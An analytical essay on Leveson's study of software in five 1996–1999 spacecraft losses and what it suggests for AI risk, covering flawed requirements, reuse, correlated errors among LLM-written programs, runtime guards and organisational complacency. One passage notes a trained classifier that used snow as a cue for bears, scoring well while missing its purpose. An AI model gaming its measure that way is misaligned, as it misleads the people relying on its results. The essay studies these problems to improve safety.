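# Nancy Leveson's review of software in spacecraft accidents as evidence on AI risk

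## What did Leveson study, and how was each spacecraft lost?

In *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* (2004), Nancy Leveson compared five space missions that went wrong between 1996 and 1999: the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter and Mars Polar Lander, a US Air Force launch on a Titan IV rocket, and the solar observatory SOHO. Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at MIT, works on the safety of systems that software controls. She wanted to know whether software was playing a growing part in aerospace accidents, and if so, what part. The paper covers conventional flight and ground software and does not discuss AI, so any lesson for AI is an inference from a different kind of system. How good that inference is depends on what happened in each case.

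Leveson relied mostly on the published reports of accident boards, the official groups that investigate a loss. Where a board had left something out, she used outside accounts, including a paper by engineers who had worked on the two Mars spacecraft and an article by James Oberg in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. She looked beyond the immediate technical fault for what she calls systemic factors, meaning why people made the error and why nobody caught it. For the Space Shuttle Challenger, the technical cause was a badly designed seal, while the systemic factors included poor problem reporting and an ineffective safety programme. She sorted the factors into three groups: flaws in the safety culture (an organisation's general attitude to risk), problems of management and organisation, and technical deficiencies such as poor specifications, reviews and tests.

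Leveson chose missions that had failed and in which software had some part, and she had no matching set of successes. We can see from her comparison what the five missions had in common, but not how often the same habits did no harm elsewhere.

### The vocabulary of safety engineering

Leveson's argument depends on a few terms that everyday speech tends to blur. A *requirement* states what a system or component must do, or must not do. For example, a car's lock controller may be required to lock every door once the car has stood closed for a minute. *Reliability* is how consistently a component does what its specification calls for. Suppose the controller locks the doors every time it should. One July afternoon, a parent straps a baby into the back, drops the keys on the front seat, shuts the doors and walks off to return a shopping trolley. A minute later, the controller meets its requirement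 and locks the doors with the baby and the keys inside.

A baby shut in a locked car with the keys is a *hazard*, a system state that leads to a loss if conditions are bad enough, such as in hot weather. *Safety* is freedom from losses, and it depends on the car, the parent, the baby and the weather together. If the baby comes to harm, that is a *system accident*, a loss caused by the way components interact, which can happen even when no component has failed. *Redundancy* means duplicating components so that one can take over when another fails. A second lock controller would not have helped here, because it would have locked the doors at the same moment.

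In *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson gives the example of a valve in an industrial plant. An engineer can determine how reliable the valve is by studying it alone, but calling it "safe" is meaningless unless the engineer knows what it connects to.

### Ariane 5

Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996, from Kourou in French Guiana, with four scientific satellites on board. It tracked its orientation with an inertial reference system, a unit of gyroscopes and accelerometers with its own computer. The rocket carried two of these units with identical hardware and software, one active and one on standby. A separate on-board computer used their readings to steer the engine nozzles.

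The units' software came almost unchanged from the previous rocket, Ariane 4. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the trouble started in a routine that aligns the unit before launch and whose results are meaningless after liftoff. Engineers on the earlier rockets had let the routine keep running for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode so that they could restart a countdown stopped in its last few seconds without a fresh alignment, which takes 45 minutes or more. They used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need the feature, but the developers kept it for commonality with Ariane 4.

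One of the values that the routine calculated depended on horizontal velocity, which, as Leveson notes, built up five times faster on Ariane 5's early trajectory than on Ariane 4's. The program converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. About 37 seconds after main engine ignition, the value passed that limit and the conversion raised an error. The developers had looked for this kind of problem and found seven variables at risk, but they protected only four. They left the other three, including this one, unprotected because they had limited the computer's workload to 80 per cent and had reasoned, correctly for Ariane 4, that those three could not grow large enough to matter.

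The error alone would not have destroyed the rocket. The specification required a unit that met any such error to report it, save a record and shut down its processor. That makes sense if errors come from random hardware faults, since a healthy backup can then take over. But both units were running the same code on the same flight, so the standby unit shut down first and the active one followed within a single 72-millisecond data cycle. The alignment routine had about ten seconds left to run, and the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board described both units as still healthy. The active unit then sent a diagnostic pattern, which the on-board computer processed as flight data, and the nozzles swung to their limits. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees out of line with the airflow, the boosters came away, and the self-destruct system fired.

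Leveson says the rocket broke up at an altitude of 2,700 m, which appears to be a slip. The inquiry board gives about 3,700 m, as does *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's summary of the board's findings. The agency's earlier notice, *Flight 501 failure* (1996), issued two days after the launch, put the rocket at 3,500 m just before it swerved. Leveson's argument does not depend on the figure.

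### Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA launched Mars Climate Orbiter in December 1998 to study the Martian weather. Sunlight pressing on its lopsided solar array slowly turned the spacecraft. Flywheels inside absorbed the turning, and small thrusters fired occasionally so that the wheels could slow down. The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board (1999) found that these firings came 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators had expected. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off course, so the navigators had to include every push in their estimate of its path. They took the sizes of the pushes from a file that ground software produced.

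The specification called for impulse, which is force multiplied by time, in newton-seconds. The file gave it in pound-seconds, and one pound of force equals 4.45 newtons. Suppose a thruster pushes with one pound of force for one second. The true impulse is 1 pound-second, or 4.45 newton-seconds. The file contains 1, which the navigation program takes as 1 newton-second, less than a quarter of the true impulse. The orbiter had a mass of 629 kg at launch, so the real change in speed is 4.45 ÷ 629, about 7.1 millimetres per second, while the navigators' model shows 1.6. An uncorrected error of 5.5 millimetres per second carries a spacecraft nearly half a kilometre further off its predicted position every day, and this one flew for more than nine months with repeated firings.

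Leveson quotes the developers' explanation that the software came from an earlier mission, Mars Global Surveyor, whose programmers had built the conversion factor of 4.45 into an equation without a comment to mark it. The new orbiter had a thruster of a different size, so its programmers replaced the equation with one from the thruster's manufacturer, which used English units and lacked the conversion factor. The matching program on board the spacecraft used metric units and was correct.

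The mistake was hard to detect partly because navigators can measure a spacecraft's speed directly only along the line to Earth, from the shift in its radio frequency, and most of the thrust ran at right angles to that line. On 15 September 1999 they made the last planned course correction, aiming for a closest approach of 226 km above Mars. Within the next week their estimate had dropped to between 150 and 170 km, and an hour before arrival it was as low as 110 km. The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board put the lowest survivable altitude at 80 km. Navigators who later redid the calculation with the right units got a closest approach of 57 km. The spacecraft went behind the planet on 23 September, 49 seconds earlier than predicted, and nobody heard from it again. It either broke up in the atmosphere or passed through and went back into orbit around the Sun.

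### Mars Polar Lander

Mars Polar Lander disappeared on 3 December 1999, ten weeks after the orbiter was lost. It sent no data during its descent, so investigators had to reconstruct what happened. In its *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), a special review board commissioned by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) concluded that the probable cause was a premature engine shutdown. The board had little doubt about this, though it could not rule out other failures.

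Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the lander might tip over. The software therefore read the sensors 100 times a second and counted two positive readings in a row from any one leg as a landing. The legs unfolded at about 1,500 m, while the lander was still hanging from its parachute. In ground tests, the jolt of unfolding usually produced a false contact signal lasting 5 to 33 milliseconds on average. A signal of 20 milliseconds or more always gave two positive readings in a row. The software then recorded that leg as having touched down and never cleared the record.

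At 40 m the radar reading enabled the engine cut-off. The software first looked for faulty sensors by checking whether any was signalling contact at that moment. None was, because the jolt had passed about a minute earlier, so the software treated the sensor as healthy, the stored result remained, and the engines shut down. Engineers on the next lander project, planned for 2001, corrected the fault by adding one line that reset the stored value. They also unfolded that lander's legs twice in a vacuum chamber at Martian temperatures, and the JPL Special Review Board reports that the signals in both trials would have stopped the engines too early.

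The published impact speed of 22 metres per second is consistent with the engines stopping 40 m above the ground, when the lander was already descending at about 13 m/s. Martian gravity is three-eighths of Earth's, or about 3.7 m/s², so the impact speed would be √(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40), or nearly 22 m/s. A fall from rest at the same height would reach only √(2 × 3.7 × 40), or about 17 m/s. Elsewhere in its report, the board rounds the published figure to about 20 m/s. *Bugs in the Space Program* (Easterbrook, 2005), a University of Toronto lecture on the same accidents, gives the intended touchdown speed as 2.4 m/s.

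### Titan IV and the Milstar satellite

On 30 April 1999 a Titan IV rocket with a Centaur upper stage left Cape Canaveral with a Milstar military communications satellite, bound for geosynchronous orbit. The Centaur's software filtered its measurements of roll, the rotation about the rocket's long axis, using a constant that an engineer had typed in by hand. The engineer entered −0.1992476 instead of −1.992476, according to Hatanaka's *A Model-based Framework for Risk Assessment in Human-Computer Controlled Systems*, an MIT thesis that Leveson supervised. Leveson does not print the number herself.

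The misplaced decimal point made the constant ten times too small, so the filter reduced the measured roll rate to zero and the control system did not correct the roll. The Centaur lost control in roll and then in the other two axes, and its small thrusters used up their fuel firing in response. Its main engine burned while the vehicle was flying erratically and left the satellite in a low elliptical orbit where it was useless. Designers had included the filter for the first Milstar. The manufacturer later found it unnecessary, but the programme kept it for consistency. This is the only one of the five cases that began with a typing error, and Leveson treats it as a partial exception to her account of software that did what its designers intended.

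### SOHO

In May 1998 SOHO, a joint European and American observatory, completed its planned two years of observing the Sun. Its operators lost contact with it on 25 June. The operations team had rewritten the procedures for commanding the spacecraft, partly to save money and partly to reduce interruptions to the science and wear on the gyroscopes. The original flight software was not at fault this time.

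Leveson takes the sequence of events in the SOHO accident from the joint NASA and ESA board. The team was routinely calibrating the three roll gyroscopes before a manoeuvre to shed built-up momentum. The new procedure unnecessarily stopped one gyroscope, Gyro A, between the two steps. After every such stop, the ground has to send a command that re-enables an automatic function on board. The person who had modified the procedure did not know this and left the command out, although the information had been circulated by email. The spacecraft entered an emergency mode in which it turns towards the Sun and operators on the ground have to guide its recovery. During the recovery, the operators switched off the wrong gyroscope, believing it was faulty, and the telemetry stopped. The on-board computer had stored the last three frames of data from before the emergency. These would have shown the state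 of the gyroscopes, in Leveson's view early enough to avoid the loss, but the operators had no way to display them in a usable form. Engineers restored communication after about four months, so SOHO, unlike the other four spacecraft, survived.

### What the boards did not investigate

Leveson complains that several boards blamed the software but, "for some unknown reason", did not look in depth at how it was developed. This complaint fits some of the five investigations better than others. The Air Force board blamed the Titan loss on inadequate software development, testing and quality assurance. But the Ariane board recorded that the project partners had agreed to leave the new rocket's trajectory out of the specification for the inertial units, without giving a reason for the decision, which Leveson calls "very strange".

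Accounts of the Mars Climate Orbiter loss disagree about the origin of the error, and each implies a different remedy. The board concluded that the programmers had not followed a specification calling for metric units, and it recommended more training. According to Oberg's article, JPL never specified the units. The developers said that the specification existed but that they lost the conversion when they replaced one equation with another.

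Leveson proposes putting more software experts on the investigation boards, but this seems only part of the answer. The Ariane board included Gilles Kahn of INRIA, the French computer science institute, and the Mars Climate Orbiter board included Peter Norvig, then head of computational sciences at NASA's Ames Research Center. Time and instructions probably mattered as much. The Ariane board had about five weeks. The Mars board published in November 1999, less than four weeks before Mars Polar Lander was due to land. It had been told to look first for anything that might help the landing, and it left the wider study of how the project had worked to a second report. Leveson's evidence is uneven as a result. She could draw on memory readouts from the recovered units for the sequence of events in the Ariane failure, but she often had only a sentence or two in a report, or nothing, on the reasons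 behind the decisions.

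## Were flawed requirements the common fault, and are they in AI?

Leveson's main technical finding is that the software in these accidents worked as its designers intended, but the intended behavior was unsafe for the spacecraft as a whole. She applies this to all five losses "except perhaps" the Titan. If she is right, more reliable software would not have prevented the other four, because it would still have carried out the flawed requirements. Elsewhere she claims only that components met their specifications "in most cases", and this weaker claim fits the evidence better.

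Unless the hardware fails, all software follows its code. Leveson's claim is therefore informative only if the software also met its written requirements, or at least did what its designers wanted. The five cases vary considerably on this test.

| Accident | What engineers had asked for | What happened | Fit with the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 | A unit that shuts down after any error | Both units shut down | Good |
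| Mars Polar Lander | Engines that stop at touchdown, with no mention of the jolt from unfolding legs | The software took the jolt for a landing | Good |
| Mars Climate Orbiter | Thruster data in metric units, on the developers' account | The file gave English units | Poor |
| SOHO | A command to re-enable an on-board function, which an email explained | The new procedure lacked the command | Arguable |
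| Titan IV | A filter constant of −1.992476 | The file held −0.1992476 | Poor |

Ariane 5 is the clearest case of flawed requirements. Mars Polar Lander fits nearly as well, although Leveson reports that its engineers had written a system-level requirement to protect against false touchdown signals. That requirement did not mention the jolt of the landing legs deploying, and neither did the software requirements. The accident board suspected that a designer or reviewer might have noticed the gap if the document had given the reason for the requirement.

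Leveson thinks such gaps are common because engineers specify what software should do but seldom what it must not do. Some standards forbid negative requirements. After the lander's loss, JPL listed the hazards of each phase of the descent, and the only software hazard it listed was "Flight software fails to execute properly". Leveson would have listed the software shutting down the descent engines too early, which engineers can design against.

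Mars Climate Orbiter's developers said nobody had designed the program to write its file in English units. If they are right, the case is a poor example of flawed requirements. The acceptance test missed the mistake because the engineers had made the same one when they worked out the expected answers by hand. The case is a much better example if Oberg is right that JPL never specified the units. Whether SOHO is an example depends on what counts as a requirement. The person who rewrote the procedure wrote what they intended, but left out a command that someone had already explained by email. Leveson thinks such information belongs in the specification, so she can fairly call this a missing requirement, though others might call it a slip.

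That leaves two good fits, one arguable case and two poor ones, which is too few to establish a common fault.

### Evidence from other spacecraft and aircraft

Leveson also relies on a study by Robyn Lutz of JPL, who examined 387 software errors that engineers had found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The potentially dangerous errors came most often from gaps between the written requirements and what the system needed, and from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system. In his blog summary of the study, *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017), Adrian Colyer puts the number of safety-related errors at 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo, or 54 per cent of the total. The study supports Leveson on where dangerous errors begin, but it offers little evidence about which errors escape testing and destroy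 spacecraft, because the engineers caught these errors before the software went into use.

A later survey, *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* by the NASA engineer Lorraine Prokop (2024), covers 55 incidents in which errors did get through. They date from 1962 to 2023, and about nine in ten were in aerospace. In 85 per cent, the software produced wrong output, and in the other 15 per cent it stopped or lagged badly. Prokop traced 58 per cent of the errors to code and logic, 16 per cent to configurable data, 15 per cent to unexpected sensor input and 11 per cent to commands from operators. She judged that extra code would have prevented 40 per cent of the incidents, and that 18 per cent were traditional programming errors (her abstract gives 16, but her table supports 18).

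The 85 per cent figure is consistent with Leveson's view that software causes accidents by doing the wrong thing and seldom by breaking down. The low share of programming errors also supports her position. The 40 per cent figure for missing code is weaker support. Prokop hesitates to treat missing code as missing requirements, because real requirements are rarely detailed enough to prevent such errors. For example, when F-22 fighters first crossed the International Date Line in 2007, their computers crashed. She asks whether someone should have written a requirement about the date line, or whether a realistic test would have been a better way to find the problem.

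Prokop also classified how the software behaved and left the root causes to later work. Her classification of Leveson's five cases depends heavily on judgement. She classes only Mars Polar Lander and SOHO as missing code, and she classes Ariane 5, Leveson's best example of flawed requirements, as a programming error. She also says that more code would not have saved Ariane 5, although it seems that code guarding the unprotected conversion would have.

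The strongest support comes from aviation. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) distinguish verification, which means checking that the finished system meets its safety requirements, from requirements validation, which means checking that those requirements deal with all the hazards. They attribute all accidents of modern aircraft to failures of validation and none to failures of verification. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers did not deal with the danger of a single faulty sensor. "All" may go too far. Prokop's list includes an Airbus A400M that crashed on a test flight in 2015 because software parameters were missing after installation, which is hard to blame on the requirements. Still, aircraft makers have become very good at verification through slow, expensive code review and testing, so it makes sense that wrong requirements cause most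 of the remaining accidents.

### Reusing software in a new setting

If safety depends on the whole system, a component's good record in one system may not carry over to another. Leveson goes further, saying that safe use in another system "provides no information about its safety in the current one". She adds that reused software is probably less safe, because its designers made their decisions for a different environment. Ariane 5's engineers trusted software that had worked well on Ariane 4. Managers of Mars Climate Orbiter accepted that its ground software was just like that of Mars Global Surveyor and did not look at the details.

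"No information" seems too strong. Ariane 4's flights were good evidence that the software would work at Ariane 4's speeds, and therefore in any part of Ariane 5's flight that stayed within them. Leveson calls the Ariane engineers' reluctance to change working software "well founded", since changes often introduce errors. She also notes that SOHO's operators wrote a new function when an existing one would have worked. A safer claim is that past use counts as evidence only as far as someone has checked that the new conditions match the old ones. Her practical advice still stands, which is to analyse reused software afresh in each new system and to remove functions the system does not need so that the analysis is feasible.

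Both steps are hard with a foundation model, a large AI model that developers build into many products. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the makers of such a model do not know where people will use it, so whoever builds each application has to do the hazard analysis. In an earlier report, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), they compare the methods they recommend for AI with those that engineers developed for off-the-shelf software in critical systems. Leveson had already complained that vendors load off-the-shelf software with features so that it will sell widely. A general-purpose model has far more abilities than such software has features, and nobody can strip it down to the few that one hospital or bank needs.

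The limits of a model are also harder to find. Ariane 5's engineers needed only to compare one number, 32,767, with the values that the new trajectory would produce. A language model has no short list of such numbers. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) gives the common example of a medical imaging system trained on patients at a university hospital and then used in a hospital for military veterans. Training tends to favour common cases over rare ones, so the error rate rises when cases that were rare in training become common. But a model's success in many different settings is some reason to expect it to work in the next one, and a better reason than a single rocket could provide.

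### Redundancy and shared mistakes

Ariane 5 carried two copies of the same program, so any design error was in both. An obvious remedy, called N-version programming, is to have separate teams write separate programs from the same specification and use the output that most of the programs agree on. It works best if the programs fail independently. Two programs that each fail on one input in a thousand would then fail together on only one in a million.

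Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that assumption. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Every program had to pass 200 tests to qualify. Knight and Leveson then ran all of them on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a program they trusted. Every program was right more than 99 per cent of the time, and six never failed.

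To work out how many shared failures to expect, let p₁ be the fraction of inputs on which the first program fails, p₂ the fraction for the second, and so on. If failures are independent, the chance that no program fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

The chance that two or more programs fail together is 1 − P₀ − P₁, where P₀ is the chance that none fails and P₁ is the chance that exactly one does. If the programs failed independently at the rates Knight and Leveson measured, this would happen on about 126 inputs in a million. They counted 1,255 such inputs, including two on which eight programs failed at once.

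Students at both universities had made the same mistakes. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which researchers had already debugged in an earlier experiment. So separate teams can fail together even when the requirement is right, because they make mistakes on the same hard parts of the problem, and a wrong requirement will lead all of them to build the wrong thing.

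The experiment used one small program, and Knight and Leveson said that voting might still help, but less than the theory of independent failures predicts. Some supporters of the technique attacked the result, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Leveson adds in her 2004 paper that redundancy brings its own complications. When NASA tested an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software, every software problem in flight came from the code that managed the redundancy.

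Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI in place of students. They tried 69 combinations of coding agent, language model and programming language, and 48 of the programs passed the entry test. If those programs had failed independently, they would have shared about 115 failures in a million inputs, but the researchers found 429. Several agents had made the same geometrical mistake of using the circle through three points where the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

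Voting in groups of three still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and Ron and colleagues take this as strong evidence for the technique. But a single bad program accounted for more than half of all the individual failures, and any two better programs could outvote it. Voting helped less against the shared mistake, and at the 95th percentile the number of failures fell only from 429 to 419.

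*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers a broader sample of twelve models and 224 programming problems, though the models were small or dated from 2025 or earlier. About 66 per cent of program pairs failed on the same tests significantly more often than chance would explain. The figure rose to 72 per cent for extreme inputs, such as the largest values a problem allows. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 per cent of the gain possible if failures were independent. When all five programs came from one model, voting achieved only 24 per cent of the possible gain.

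Models share wrong answers outside programming too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, lower than the best single model, which scored 90.5 per cent. Yet at least one model had the right answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions.

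It is unclear whether better models will make more varied mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that nearly every pair of models agreed on wrong answers more often than chance, and that the more accurate models agreed most. Nogueira and colleagues found the reverse for code, where the stronger models had more distinctive failures. Anyone who uses one model to check another would benefit from measuring how far their mistakes overlap, since choosing models from different makers does little to guarantee that their mistakes will differ.

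### Behaviour that nobody specified

Colyer noted several of these parallels as early as 2017, mostly as asides in his summary of Leveson's paper. He likened software reuse to transfer learning, in which developers adapt a model trained for one task to perform another. He also asked where deep neural networks stand if safety depends on software that people can understand, and how learned behaviour fits with Leveson's call to document the reasons behind a design.

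Colyer also saw that formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program matches its specification, would not fix wrong requirements, because those come from the designers' own thinking. An engineer could have correctly proved that Ariane 5's inertial units shut down after every error, as specified, and the rocket would still have broken up. Colyer acknowledged that writing a formal specification might at least make designers think harder. Leveson has since made the same case against relying on formal proof, and has asked how engineers could assure that a component built with AI meets its safety requirements.

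With a trained model the trouble starts earlier, because often nobody has written a full requirement to prove anything against. Developers choose examples and feedback, and training adjusts the model until its outputs score well. The National Academies' report treats the data as the specification, which is incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. Requirements for conventional software can be incomplete too. Lutz and Mikulski's *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* reports that engineers go on discovering what spacecraft software needs to do after it is in use. But a reviewer who knew about the jolt could have noticed that it was missing from Mars Polar Lander's software requirements, whereas nobody can review millions of training examples in that way.

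Checking the finished system is harder as well. Engineers normally show that a system meets its specification by understanding how it works in every circumstance, which Bloomfield and Rushby explain is seldom possible for learned behaviour. They also consider current AI components unreliable enough to be a significant source of failure in their own right. This limits how far Leveson's finding applies to AI. When a language model invents a court case, it has failed to do what its developers and users wanted, rather than faithfully carried out a flawed requirement.

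Bloomfield and Rushby would therefore put less trust in the AI component and surround it with simpler, conventionally engineered guards that check its behaviour as it runs. These guards still need good requirements, because someone has to decide what they should block. Some guards may also need AI themselves. A guard for a self-driving car, for instance, has to recognise other vehicles on the road.

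Training can also produce a fault much closer to the ones Leveson described, where a system does well on the measure its developers set but serves the purpose behind it badly. The National Academies' report mentions a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. That rule scores well on photographs where the bears stand in snow and the dogs don't, but it could mislabel a dog standing in snow. The system learned the rule in training, so a reviewer could not have found it by reading the code.

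## Did complacency cause the losses, and does it threaten AI developers?

People reviewed the flawed requirements behind these losses, ran the tests and in some cases saw odd readings beforehand, but their organisations failed to act. Leveson thinks the main reason was complacency, by which she means overconfidence and a habit of discounting risk. She calls it "the root cause of most of the other accident factors". She thinks it usually follows success, because a team that has done something difficult many times begins to treat it as safe and cuts the checks that might have shown otherwise.

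Some of her evidence is about attitudes. The Mars Climate Orbiter board found that after 30 years of successful navigation at JPL, people widely believed that "orbiting Mars is routine" and paid too little attention to what might go wrong. The Ariane board noted that engineers assumed software was correct until someone showed it was faulty. Three months before SOHO was lost, a ground software problem triggered its emergency mode, and a shortcut during the recovery triggered it again. A full review of the software and procedures was supposed to follow, but managers gave other work priority. The SOHO board concluded that the earlier recoveries had made the operators too confident that they could manage another.

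### Staff cuts and early warnings

Leveson judges managers more by their spending than by their statements about safety. The Titan programme office had nobody permanently assigned to the Centaur's software. It had decided that the software was "mature, stable, and had not experienced problems in the past", and that its limited resources should go to hardware. Between 1994 and the 1999 launch, it halved its support for monitoring software development and testing. It also sharply cut the number of engineers working on launch operations.

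NASA had given SOHO a dedicated operations director for its launch and first checks in orbit. Over time, NASA reduced the role to one official who spent less than 10 per cent of his time on the spacecraft. ESA was still responsible for SOHO's safety but had only enough staff for routine situations.

The operators of Mars Climate Orbiter had more warning than those of the other missions. For the first four months of the flight, navigators could not use the thruster files because they had formatting errors and wrong data about the spacecraft's orientation. The programmers hurried the repair, testing whether a file would move across the file server but not whether its contents were right. Within a week of the repair, the files were clearly understating how far the thruster firings pushed the spacecraft off course. The navigators raised the discrepancies only informally, and nobody checked the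 figures by hand. The operators did not learn until long after launch that the spacecraft was sending down its own data, which they could have compared with the files.

### How the Titan warning went astray

A rocket on its pad turns with the Earth. At Cape Canaveral's latitude, it rolls about 7 degrees an hour around its long axis, which a working guidance unit should detect. The Centaur's unit kept reporting a roll rate of zero because the mistyped filter constant had wiped out the measurement. Anyone who knew the expected rate could have seen that the reading was wrong.

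A guidance engineer at the launch site did notice the problem. She rang Lockheed Martin in Denver, which had designed the constants, and left a voicemail asking someone to call her or her supervisor. She also emailed her supervisor, who was on holiday until the following Monday, when she was due to work the second shift. In Denver, the engineer who had specified the filter values listened to the voicemail with his own supervisor. They called the launch-site supervisor, who had just returned. He could not find her email during the call and said he would ring back. By the time he did, the engineer who understood the filter had left the room. According to Leveson, the Denver engineers never spoke directly to the engineer who had noticed the problem.

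Engineers ran further tests just before the launch because of the odd readings. The tests used default constants instead of the ones loaded on the rocket, so they could not reveal the error. On launch day the roll rate still read zero, but nobody was assigned to watch it or had a reference figure to compare it with.

Earlier checks had missed the error in similar ways. The contractor hired to verify the software independently also used default values, and its Denver office did not know that its Cleveland office was checking only the design. The government's software inspectors did not know that an engineer typed in the constants by hand. Quality assurance staff confirmed that the form listing the constants had all the right signatures. The test equipment could have run the real constants, but after a series of corporate mergers, none of the remaining engineers knew this.

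### From oversight to insight

The Air Force and NASA were both moving from "oversight" of contractors, in which the customer prescribed how to do the work and checked each step, to "insight", in which it set objectives and let the contractor decide how to meet them. Leveson accepts that both are legitimate styles of management, but she says that on Titan and the Mars missions the change seems to have meant cutting staff and budgets without making anyone responsible for particular critical tasks. The Air Force had no overall plan for the launch engineers who remained, so they decided for themselves which tasks to do and which data to study closely. JPL exercised almost no oversight of the contractor's work on Mars Climate Orbiter. On SOHO, NASA handed management to the project scientist, and the board found that this encouraged decisions that favoured scientific results over spacecraft safety.

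At least some of these projects had formal channels for reporting problems, but people used email and voicemail instead. Part of the Mars Climate Orbiter team did not use JPL's reporting procedure, called Incident, Surprise, Anomaly. Titan staff were unsure how to report the roll rate because it counted as a "concern" and not a "deviation", terms that the board did not explain. The boards did not establish why people avoided the formal channels. Leveson suspects that they were too much trouble to use, and suggests that reporting a hazard should take little more effort than adding a recipient to an email.

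Easier reporting would have solved only part of the problem, because someone must also have the duty and the time to deal with the reports. SOHO's operators reported that they had difficulty reading its telemetry, and the same difficulty later kept them from seeing the state of the gyroscopes. Their report stayed open for four years.

### Is complacency the right explanation?

The Titan story is an odd example of complacency, because so many of the people in it were trying to help. Leveson writes at one point that nobody in Denver seemed to take the warnings seriously, but her fuller account describes two Denver engineers listening to the voicemail and returning the call. They had no direct line of communication with the person who had seen the fault and no rule for what to do next, so a careful person could have failed in their position.

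Tight budgets could also explain the cuts. NASA ran its Mars missions under a policy called "Faster, Better, Cheaper", and Leveson says that many of the staff were overworked, sometimes through their own dedication. A manager with too little money has to cut something, even if worried about the result. The evidence for overconfidence is stronger where someone recorded a reason. The Titan office dismissed software risk because the software had a good record, but that record was no evidence about a number that an engineer had just typed in by hand. The Mars Climate Orbiter board's remark about "routine" is also evidence of overconfidence.

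Of the five accidents, Ariane 5 offers the weakest evidence that complacency caused the loss. Leveson says complacency was present in every accident, but she also complains that the Ariane board wrote almost nothing about organisation or management. The board criticised a culture that prepared only for random hardware failures. But the engineers had looked for variables that might overflow, and it is hard to tell from the board's account whether overconfidence or a bad division of work kept them from checking those variables against the new trajectory.

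A larger difficulty is that Leveson studied only missions that went wrong. Suppose an agency flies 50 missions, makes cuts like Titan's on 40 of them, and loses five. Even if the cuts made no difference, the chance that all five losses would fall among those 40 is

40/50 × 39/49 × 38/48 × 37/47 × 36/46 ≈ 0.31.

So an investigator who looked only at the lost missions would find, almost a third of the time, that all of them had cuts by chance alone. The numbers are invented, but Leveson says that budgets are nearly always too small and that safety and operations are often cut first. If so, many successful missions must have had similar cuts.

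The Space Shuttle offers a partial comparison. Leveson notes that many of the organisational faults that contributed to the loss of Challenger in 1986 also contributed to the loss of Columbia in 2003, either because NASA had never properly fixed them or because they had come back. The Shuttle flew 87 times between the two accidents and landed safely each time. Some of those flights must have taken place while the same faults were present, which suggests that an organisation can have such faults for years before they contribute to a loss. That is compatible with her view that success breeds overconfidence, but it also means that the faults are a poor predictor of whether a particular mission will fail.

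Hindsight distorts the evidence further. Leveson warns that once investigators know what the error was, they can always think of a test that would have caught it, but they can seldom show that anyone would have chosen that test beforehand. The head of the Mars Climate Orbiter board told reporters that an end-to-end test would probably have found the units error, which is the kind of statement she warns about. The same caution should apply to warnings, because boards do not count the voicemails that raised concerns before successful launches. The zero roll rate is stronger evidence than most warnings because the reading was physically impossible, regardless of how the launch turned out.

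Leveson's talk of a root cause is also in some tension with her paper on systems theory, where she says there is "no basis" for separating the cause of an accident from the factors that merely contributed to it. Investigators tend to stop at a cause that is familiar or politically acceptable, or that they know how to fix. Her example is two American helicopters that friendly forces shot down over Iraq in 1994. The official report listed the helicopter pilots' use of the wrong radio frequency among the events that led to the loss. An independent account found that their commander had told them to use it, to reduce a different danger. The Titan managers might also look less complacent if someone had traced who set their budget.

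Leveson can reply that she objects to picking one event out of a chain, whereas complacency is a lasting condition of an organisation. She uses the phrase "systemic or root causes" in the same paper. But that reply does not explain why complacency should rank above unclear responsibility or lack of money, and STAMP, the accident model she introduces there, does not usually single out one factor.

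The most serious problem with blaming complacency is that it can explain almost any record, good or bad, so it is unclear what evidence could count against it. SOHO's operators recovered their spacecraft twice, and the board saw this as a source of overconfidence. Mars Climate Orbiter's files failed for four months, and Leveson sees the team's continued trust in them as a sign of denial.

One way to test whether complacency causes losses is to measure its signs before anyone knows how a mission will end. An agency could record how much of each project's budget goes to independent checks, how long safety reports stay open, and what share of warnings get an answer from someone qualified to judge them. Leveson's paper does not compare missions on measures like these. Her claim would be weaker if missions that scored badly succeeded as often as the rest, or if the badly scoring projects had usually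 been short of money rather than overconfident.

Leveson's evidence on Titan, Mars Climate Orbiter and SOHO shows that signs of trouble reached people inside the organisation in time, but nobody was clearly responsible for acting on them. This finding is narrower than her claim about complacency, but it doesn't require guessing at people's attitudes, and an outsider can look for the same weakness in other organisations.

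### Process errors at AI developers

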